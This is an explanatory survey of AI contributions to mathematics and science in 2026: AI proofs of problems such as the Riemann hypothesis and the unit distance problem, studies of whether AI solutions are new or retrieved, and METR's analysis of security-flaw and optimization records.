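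Each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x. If a zero has real part b, its wave grows about as fast as xᵇ, so the zeros with the largest real parts determine how large the error can become. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros lie on the center line, where the real part is 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly the square root of x.

Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any band of fixed width within the strip. Mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver along the edge that narrows as you go up the map. OpenAI's model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetric about the center line, none can have a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros.

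This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰, and the estimate is now known to be off by at most about 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to about 10⁴⁰. The weaker statement had seemed nearly as hard to prove as the full one. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of it as "complete science fiction."

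The proof has a Lean version, and the statement to be checked is only nine lines long. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

The same theorem covers a family of related functions, called L-functions, which describe patterns such as how many primes end in 7. It therefore also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. The release included a separate proof that these don't exist, and within a month mathematicians had made it much simpler. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford got an elegant version by talking the proof through with Astra. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate who had worked on the hypergraph problem in March, shortened the proof to three pages. So an AI proof that is unreadable at first can become readable, at least if it is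 short enough for people to start working on.

### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

The equation y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. It also has solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. Other equations, such as 2x = 1, have a solution in fractions (here x = 1/2) but none in whole numbers.

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method for deciding whether a given equation of this sort, with any number of unknowns, has a solution in whole numbers. Trying numbers one after another is not enough, because the search never ends if there is no solution. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no such method exists. They had found a way to turn any computer program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. A method for solving Hilbert's problem could therefore be used to determine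 whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do that.

The 1970 proof doesn't settle the question for fractions, because an equation with no whole-number solutions may still have fractional ones. The obvious plan was to add equations that force the unknowns to be whole numbers, so that every whole-number question could be translated into a question about fractions. Nobody found such equations.

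OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages that no general method exists for fractions either, and it did so without defining the whole numbers in this way. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release, so an error in one of them would invalidate it. This is a risk when hundreds of results appear on the same day and build on each other.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three AI results of 2026 concern the Riemann hypothesis. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the center line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a rare exception would not change the percentage. In October, OpenAI's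 theorem showed that part of the strip around that line contains no zeros. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved that every zero lies on the line.

Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between the months of expert guidance behind this proof and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than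 of what a model can do alone.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Reading them at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months. His attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

Mathematicians accepted the proof within about a day anyway. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

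1. The statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it on their own machines and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Each step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

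The volunteers ran the last check on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. The proof could be wrong only if all of these independent programs failed on it, two of them in a way that their designers have proved impossible. Few proofs written by people have been checked so thoroughly.

According to Torres, on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aimed to prove the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

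However, checking the proof in Lean doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Their solution got much less attention.

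### How unusual was 2026?

People also solve famous problems, so a list of striking AI results doesn't show how far they depart from the normal pace of mathematics. djbinder (2026) tried to measure this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often research papers mention them and then looking at when each was resolved. Unlike a ranking by experts in 2026, this method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what AI has just done.

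AI alone, or people with heavy help from AI, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four. The recent pace is about 70 times the earlier average of less than one a year.

Counting mentions is biased toward old problems with well-known names, which AI companies also prefer because solving them makes news. The pace of solving obscure problems may have changed by a different amount. But this bias can't explain much of the difference, since mathematicians were already trying to solve the famous problems for the same reason.

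djbinder also tested the claim that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This would make sense if models won mainly by searching for objects that a program can check. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was almost the same, at 21%. So models disprove conjectures about as often as people do, or slightly less.

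### What is still open

The best-known problem that remains unsolved is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for instance, but no known method solves very large sudokus quickly. Almost all specialists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but proving it means showing that no possible program can solve those problems efficiently, including programs nobody has thought of.

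AI has solved a simpler version of P versus NP. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed asking the same kind of question about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. One of his examples was the permanent, a number computed from a grid. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. In August, OpenAI's model proved that formulas for the permanent of an n × n grid must have a length of at least about n⁴/log n, which didn't rule out an efficient method. In late November Anthropic released a proof that there is none. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP itself because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can look at individual digits and choose their next step accordingly.

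Open problems have also become harder to identify, because solutions now appear faster than people can check them. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were unsolved on January 1, 2026, and gives the probability that a public solution to each exists. A problem is labeled "likely open" only if this probability is below 10%.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). Specialists disagree about how close a proof is. After the November results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, sees no promising approach. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stands by his old prediction that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine."

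## Are the solutions new ideas, new combinations or retrieved results?

A model can answer an open question correctly without producing a new idea. It may have retrieved an answer that somebody had already published, or combined known ideas that nobody had combined before. It may also have used a technique that was new to mathematicians. Checking the proof doesn't show which of these happened, because a copied proof passes as easily as an original one.

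Researchers search the literature and test models without internet access to check whether a solution was retrieved. Specialists trace the steps of a proof back to earlier work to see whether it combines known ideas. Showing that a technique is new is hardest, partly because a search can miss an earlier source.

### Answers that were already published

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were the lost ones that Sawhney and Sellke had found in the literature, and Bloom corrected Weil within days, according to Live in the Future. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that Weil deleted his post.

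Finding those solutions was still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) notes that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems others had already solved. The mistake came from reading too much into the word "open," which on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried to separate new solutions from old ones. In December 2025 they gave all 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia includes a step that checks its arguments in ordinary language, and 212 answers passed this step as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded them:

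| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Eight of the 13 good answers were not new. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in three it had worked out its own solution, but the mathematicians later found an earlier one. The other five seemed to be new, but three of them settled only one part of a multi-part problem.

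Searching for earlier solutions took more work than checking the proofs. At one point nine of the answers seemed new, but the number fell to five as the mathematicians read more and consulted outside experts. A later overview, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), counts only four. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it quite likely that people had found the remaining solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them.

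Some of the answers turned out to be old. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, and other people later got the same one from GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle. Somebody then noticed that the problem was a variant of one that China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another of the 700 problems, though the paper's authors apparently didn't realize that they had solved an Erdős problem.

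Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscoveries and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions. But logs can't rule out copying, because a model may reproduce a solution it learned in training, perhaps from a source that mentions it only indirectly, without citing it or leaving a trace in the log. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism," and a Lean proof would not expose it either.

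None of the five answers that seemed new would have made a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. The best of them, on problem 1051, didn't seem to follow any particular human argument, though it used a classical idea. People and AI then extended it into a paper together.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 should not be called a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Counting only the answers that seemed new gives 5 in 700, or 0.7%.

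### Can a model find a recent result again?

Searching the literature after the fact is slow and never quite complete. A rediscovery test avoids some of this work by asking a model to find a result published after its training data end. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) built such a test from 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and solved later that year. They added 90 problems that remain open. All 200 are stated in Lean.

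The agents work under three conditions:

- **Closed book:** the agent can write and run code but cannot look anything up.
- **Frozen retrieval:** the agent can search papers, Wikipedia and a mathematics forum, but only as they stood before January 6, 2026.
- **Live web:** the agent can read anything online, including the published solution.

An answer counts only if two independent Lean checkers accept it. The first compiles the proof and compares its statement with the original. The second is Comparator, which FrontierMath Erdős also uses.

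Yao and colleagues ran seven agents on 40 of the solved problems. Each agent had one attempt of up to three hours per problem in each condition. Left alone, some agents gave up within minutes, so in one set of runs the software kept sending them back to work. This table shows how many of the 40 problems they solved in those runs:

| Model | Closed book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
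| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Access to the older literature made no consistent difference to how often agents solved problems, but access to the live web made a very large difference. Agents with live web access solved problems 181 times across all runs, and in 167 of those cases they had fetched a source that contained or led to the published solution. For example, agents failed in all 28 attempts at Erdős problem 152 without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or a forum thread that links to a Lean proof.

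A model may have learned a solution or the methods behind it in training, even if the solution was published after its training data ended, because an earlier model from the same company may have solved the problem. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solutions, and OpenAI's models were involved in 46 of those. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that exclude problems solved by an earlier model from the same company, which leaves OpenAI's models with 15 of the 40 problems. GPT-6.1 Sol solved four of those 15, a higher share than its seven of 40, so this kind of leakage probably doesn't explain its successes.

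A late date can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues removed a problem from an earlier version of their list after finding that its answer was already in the older literature.

AI systems had been the first to solve 27 of the 40 problems, so the low closed-book scores don't mean that AI can't find these results. Those systems were often stronger or had more time than the agents in this test, which included neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable. The test is a better measure of how much of an agent's success comes from looking things up than of the most that AI can discover.

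### Asking a model to discover relativity

Hassabis has proposed a rediscovery test with a much earlier cutoff. Researchers would train a model only on text written by about 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. No source from 1911 contains the theory, and the model could not have learned it from an earlier model from the same company.

This test would be hard to do well. A single reprint with a modern introduction, or a scanned book with the wrong date, could reveal the answer. Researchers have already trained small language models only on old text, but far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model is trained on today, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. The prompt could also give too much help, because asking how to reconcile gravity with the finite speed of light supplies a question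 that Einstein had to choose for himself.

Success would be strong evidence against retrieval, but it would not show whether the solution was a new combination or a new technique. Einstein described gravity using the geometry of curved space, which he took from Riemann and later mathematicians. If general relativity counts as a new idea, joining two distant fields can sometimes be enough to produce one.

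### The unit distance problem

The best-documented example of AI joining two distant fields is the May 2026 result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing, for example, has 180 such pairs.

You can get more pairs at unit distance by shrinking a large grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. If you pick the distance 5, a point well inside the grid has 12 partners instead of 4, because you can reach a partner by moving 5 steps in one direction, or 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other (3² + 4² = 5²). In 1946 Erdős used this idea to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs from n points, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

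OpenAI's model proved that some arrangements can. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument. A grid point can be written as a single number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof swaps these numbers for ones from richer systems called number fields:

1. Choose a number field in which each number corresponds to f points at once, one in each of f separate planes. A suitable collection of its numbers forms a regular grid in all f planes together.
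2. Find many numbers in this grid that lie exactly 1 from the origin in every plane.
3. Take all the grid points in a large region. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 to a grid point moves it by exactly 1 in every plane.
4. Keep only one of the planes. No two points land in the same place, and the pairs from step 3 are still exactly 1 apart.

To see why this beats Erdős's grid, suppose the region has n = 1,000^f points and each has 2^f partners. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 partners. The number of pairs is therefore roughly n^1.1, and the exponent stays near 1.1 however large f becomes.

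The real gain is far smaller. In the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra part of the exponent would double the number of pairs only when the number of points had roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits. But the conjecture ruled out any fixed gain in the exponent, so even this one disproves it. A human follow-up, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), appeared the same month.

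The hard part is finding number fields for larger and larger f without making the grid too sparse. These fields come from class field theory, a branch of number theory that most people working on arrangements of points never use. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich published a way to build an infinite tower of such fields.

Mathematicians had used most of the other parts before. They had built error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres from similar towers, and step 2 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The model's additions were letting f grow without limit in this problem and the two lemmas that turn the resulting grids into points in a plane. This is recombination rather than retrieval, because nobody had put these parts together. The model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" in its reasoning when it turned toward the right area of mathematics.

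Bloom thought people had missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem and seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed. They would also have had to think other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would complete the construction. Patel had expected models to notice this sort of missed connection a year earlier.

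The mathematicians who examined the proof admired it to different degrees. The combinatorialist Noga Alon called it an outstanding achievement and pointed out that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and still less when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction in a natural, though very difficult, way. He asked whether mathematicians now understand this kind of geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes." The proof showed that number theory has more to offer to this area than they had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

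People also improved the argument. The model had used several prime numbers to build its fields, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, realized after reading the proof that one prime was enough.

### Filling gaps or breaking new ground

Bloom later put the question more generally in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*. He pictured mathematics as a spiky shape, because specialists have pushed outward in many separate directions. The shape's convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around it, which includes the gaps between the spikes. Bloom wrote that AI had so far worked in these gaps, connecting existing ideas "often in creative and unexpected ways," and asked whether it could also expand the hull.

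The convex hull is a helpful picture, but it can't be taken literally. A mixture of two points always stays inside their hull, whereas joining two theorems can produce a result that isn't apparent from either one. Every proof also consists of small permitted steps, which is why Lean can check it. If combining such steps counts as staying inside the hull, no person has ever left it either. It seems more useful to ask how many pieces a solution joins and how hard it was to see that they belonged together.

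Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar point in an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026. He described a continuum from applying a well-known technique to developing a new one, and suggested that a new technique might just be 100 different things put together. He thought developing one was at least partly a matter of time, because mathematicians usually have to think about a problem for months before an idea comes.

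The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of Alon's co-authors, suggests measuring where a proof falls on such a continuum by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ combinations, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to work out the rest. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations and 30 give more than a billion, so a proof that needs a few more hints is much harder to find.

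For the unit distance proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is a single choice between proving and disproving the conjecture, but Gowers gives it extra weight because almost everybody expected the conjecture to be true. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try a sequence of number fields of increasing dimension. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short.

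He compares it with a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who nearly solved a related Erdős problem about how many different distances a set of points must have. Their proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious link to the problem, so he thinks experts would have needed a much longer list. It also gave mathematicians tools that they later used on many other problems.

Gowers calls this wild speculation, and he puts no number on either proof. He also admits he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he didn't expect the relief to last, and he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

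### What specialists thought of the later proofs

One of OpenAI's ten results from August concerned games for two players who share quantum particles but cannot talk to each other. It addressed how fast their chance of winning every copy of a game falls as they play more copies at once. Henry Yuen had proved a partial answer in 2016. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his own stopped and gets further with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in two other areas. That would make the proof a new combination of existing knowledge, though possibly no single person had all of it.

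Roman Sauer recognized his own work in two of the October solutions. In his comment for Proofs and Prompts, he says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of his replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart." He calls both solutions "deeply creative."

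So Sauer found the solutions creative even though he knew where an important part of them came from. His reaction is more informative than general amazement because he is the person best placed to know what the trick could already do. But he reacted within days of the release, and his reaction covers two of the 372 problems.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has a zero-free strip, drew more praise for its result than for its originality. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a strong result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH," the full Riemann hypothesis. On originality, they quote another reader, who wrote "nothing much" with a question mark. They add that the paper introduces a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after you remove those divisible by certain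 primes. The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together.

Calegari was describing the result, which astonished him, while the other reader was describing the method. A modest extension of known methods can produce a surprising theorem if nobody had realized what those methods could prove. Similarly, a mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said that a human with such a result would get "an instant Fields Medal." The remark shows how much mathematicians wanted the result, but it is little evidence of where the ideas came from.

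It is hard to judge even roughly how original the method is in the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, because specialists can't yet trace most of its steps to earlier work without a readable version.

### Is human mathematics any different?

A common reply is that people also work by recombining existing ideas. Sauer's remark about the bag of tricks supports this, as does the history of the unit distance proof. When people used class field towers from number theory to build codes, other mathematicians regarded the work as original. It would be inconsistent to credit those researchers with a new idea but dismiss a model that did much the same thing in another field.

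Even the standard examples of deep human work contain a lot of borrowing. Guth and Katz brought unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry, and Einstein borrowed the geometry he used in general relativity. If this borrowing makes their work "mere recombination", the label also applies to nearly everything that mathematicians and physicists admire.

The reply shows that recombination can be creative, but some recombinations are deeper than others. A solution that adds one step to a known argument and one that needs 30 surprising hints both combine existing ideas, yet only the second would have been very hard for an expert to find. Some human work has also given mathematicians a new way to think. Galois, for example, studied equations through the symmetries of their solutions, and later mathematicians used groups of symmetries in almost every part of mathematics. None of the verdicts on AI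 proofs so far describes anything on that scale.

The reply also doesn't excuse a missing citation. Human mathematicians who combine other people's ideas are expected to credit them, and a model that has absorbed an argument in training may fail to do so. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations in its future releases.

### What would count as a new technique?

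Bloom suggests looking at whether the methods used to solve a problem later lead to solutions of other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand an area or are only tricks that work once. Litt agrees that it is easier to tell in retrospect whether a model did something new or just used more computing power on existing ideas.

Litt also mentions that people who have read a solution are tempted to underestimate how hard the problem was. Judgments recorded before a problem is solved help prevent this. In April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of his ten favorite Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial, so he could hardly claim a month later that it had been easy.

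Litt's own opinion changed, and the change is hard to attribute to hindsight. In the early 2026 interview, he said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) later quoted him calling the unit distance result the first produced by an AI on its own that he found "exciting in itself."

Later work is evidence of a new technique only if it reuses the method, and not just the theorem. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the zero-free strip. But many theorems in number theory assume something about the zeros of the zeta function, so a paper can use the result without using any idea from its proof. Using the new sieve to solve an unrelated problem would be stronger evidence. Reuse by people outside the company would also be stronger evidence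 than citations among papers that one model produced and one company released on the same day.

This can happen only if a person or another model understands the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked this proof by October 19, unlike other recent ones. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the "clever new ideas" in all 372 solutions once they understood them. People can test this prediction over the coming years by counting how often mathematicians borrow the methods.

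DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized and generalized it and made it part of their shared knowledge. They regard the October release as pollution because it uses up the limited attention this process needs. Their view is hard to accept as an account of truth, since a theorem doesn't become false when nobody reads its proof. It is more persuasive about technique, because a method that exists only in an unread file has not yet helped anyone solve another problem.

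Searching the literature can only lower the number of results that seem new, as it did when Feng and colleagues' count fell from nine to five. Later reuse can show that more of the methods are valuable, but it takes much longer to appear. A count made in December 2026, only two months after the largest release, is therefore likely to include some ideas that will turn out to be old and miss some that will turn out to be important.

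## What has AI discovered outside mathematics?

Few fields outside mathematics keep lists of open problems, so it is hard to say what share of their problems AI has solved. In an August 2026 study, METR instead examined whether the total number of discoveries, by people and machines together, had begun to grow faster.

Suppose people find 100 security flaws a year in some program. An AI company then announces that its model has found 30, but people would have found 20 of those that year anyway, so the total rises only from 100 to 110. Using the total also avoids having to divide the credit for mixed work like the M23 polynomial.

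METR collected dated records of three kinds of discovery: security flaws in software, solutions to mathematical problems, and optimizations, which are faster or better ways of doing a fixed task. It plotted each series and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might start to show.

METR calls its conclusions "very loose observations." AI agents collected and analyzed all the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The data also leave out discoveries that companies keep secret. We don't know how many discoveries people would have made in 2026 without AI, so a rise could have another cause, such as more people looking.

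*Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) counted papers posted to a large online archive. The number in the archive's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other large categories had grown only slightly faster than before. A paper isn't necessarily a discovery, so METR looked for series in which each entry is a specific finding.

### Many more security flaws

Reports of security flaws rose sharply in 2026. The table shows METR's counts for four software makers or products. cURL transfers data over networks, and OpenSSL encrypts connections.

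| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to | 2026 flaws marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 | 26 |

The 2026 figures cover only part of the year. At the same rates, OpenSSL would have about 11 times as many flaws in the full year as in 2025, cURL about eight times as many, and Firefox and Microsoft between two and three times as many. The US national database of flaws in all kinds of software had as many entries by early August as in all of 2025.

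AI's share of these discoveries is less clear. AI is credited with almost half of the OpenSSL flaws but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. The credits may understate AI's role, since Microsoft wrote in July that AI was helping defenders discover more problems. They may also overstate it in places. For 14 of the 15 marked cURL flaws, the record shows only that the finder works for an AI security company, not how they found the flaw.

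Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. In cURL, however, flaws with the lowest severity rating rose from seven in 2025 to 22 in 2026, while more serious ones rose from two to 14. Only three of those 14 were marked as AI finds, and most of the flaws marked this way were minor.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has also grown slowly. It rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, according to the security company VulnCheck, while the number of disclosed flaws rose 45%. Perhaps many of the new finds are of little use to attackers. Attackers may also start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, and VulnCheck thinks it is too early to tell.

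The rate of discovery has clearly gone up, but this is only weak evidence that AI has abilities that people lack. Most of the increase seems to come from doing familiar work on a larger scale, as with the flaws that AI found in Linux.

### Optimization records that hardly moved

METR saw no comparable jump in its seven series of optimization records. The most detailed series is for the chess program Stockfish. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so even a small change in the pace of improvement should eventually show up. Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one accepted change, a patch from July 2026 that made the program 0.6% faster.

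AI has set records in two contests for training small neural networks quickly. In the nanoGPT contest, people try to train a language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Contributors credit AI with five improvements, which make up a fairly small share of the total progress. People began setting records regularly in September 2025 after months of little progress, and some of them may have used AI without mentioning it.

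The other contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that the network must learn to recognize. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record training time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. People had made improvements of that size before.

The remaining four series move too rarely to show much about seven months of 2026:

- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers (such as how many trucks to send), has one major release a year. The last four releases made it 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster.
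- MIPLIB, a public library of the same kind of problem, got its largest waves of better solutions in late 2019 and early 2020.
- The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text, has had no new record since October 2023.
- The matrix multiplication exponent had improved only six times since 2010. AlphaEvolve has since helped lower it again, by a tiny amount.

A lack of acceleration in Stockfish is therefore fairly good evidence that language models have not changed computer chess, but in the Hutter Prize it is hardly evidence of anything.

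### Why flaws and not records?

METR suggests four possible reasons for the difference. The first is money. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing security flaws, and no one is likely to spend that much on a chess program. But money can't be the whole explanation, because TTT-Discover set records for about $500 each.

Some kinds of discovery may also be harder for language models, either by nature or because companies have trained the models less for them. Stockfish's developers have tested small changes automatically for more than a decade, so the easy improvements may be gone. This seems plausible for chess, but models still found flaws in OpenSSL after experts had examined it closely for years.

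Secrecy could also hide progress. An AI company that finds a faster way to train models has a good reason not to tell its competitors. This might explain the slow public progress on nanoGPT, but not on chess or MIPLIB, where companies have much less to gain from hiding a result. Security flaws, by contrast, usually become public once somebody has fixed them.

Finally, METR may just have better data on some fields than on others. A change in pace will show up sooner in a field with a public, numbered list of every discovery than in one that releases data once a year.

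Spending and data quality together seem to explain most of the pattern, but the study can't separate their effects. Its results also became outdated quickly. In August METR judged that mathematical discovery had accelerated "somewhat," and by December AI had helped resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems. Other series that were flat in August may also have changed since.

### Designing proteins that attach to a target

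All of METR's series come from work that people do on computers. In biology, somebody has to make and test each candidate, so a model can't learn from thousands of attempts in an afternoon.

Protein design is roughly the reverse of what AlphaFold does. A designer starts with a job, such as attaching to a certain spot on another protein, and looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into a shape that can do that job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, tested whether a general language model could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

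Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, describes how the first experiment combined the language model with specialized ones:

1. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for very small proteins that would grip a chosen spot on a target.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialized model, chose the amino acids for each shape.
3. Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, two more specialized models, filtered out unpromising candidates.
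4. The protein company Onava made the remaining 322 designs and measured whether they attached to their targets.

The five targets were all human proteins. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

An existing tool could have done the same job, and probably better. RFdiffusion, a specialized model from 2023, had an overall success rate of 19% on five targets, three of which were also in OpenAI's test. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its 10.9% is lower but points out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as binding. Because specialized models did the filtering in OpenAI's test, the 10.9% is not GPT-6.2's own success rate.

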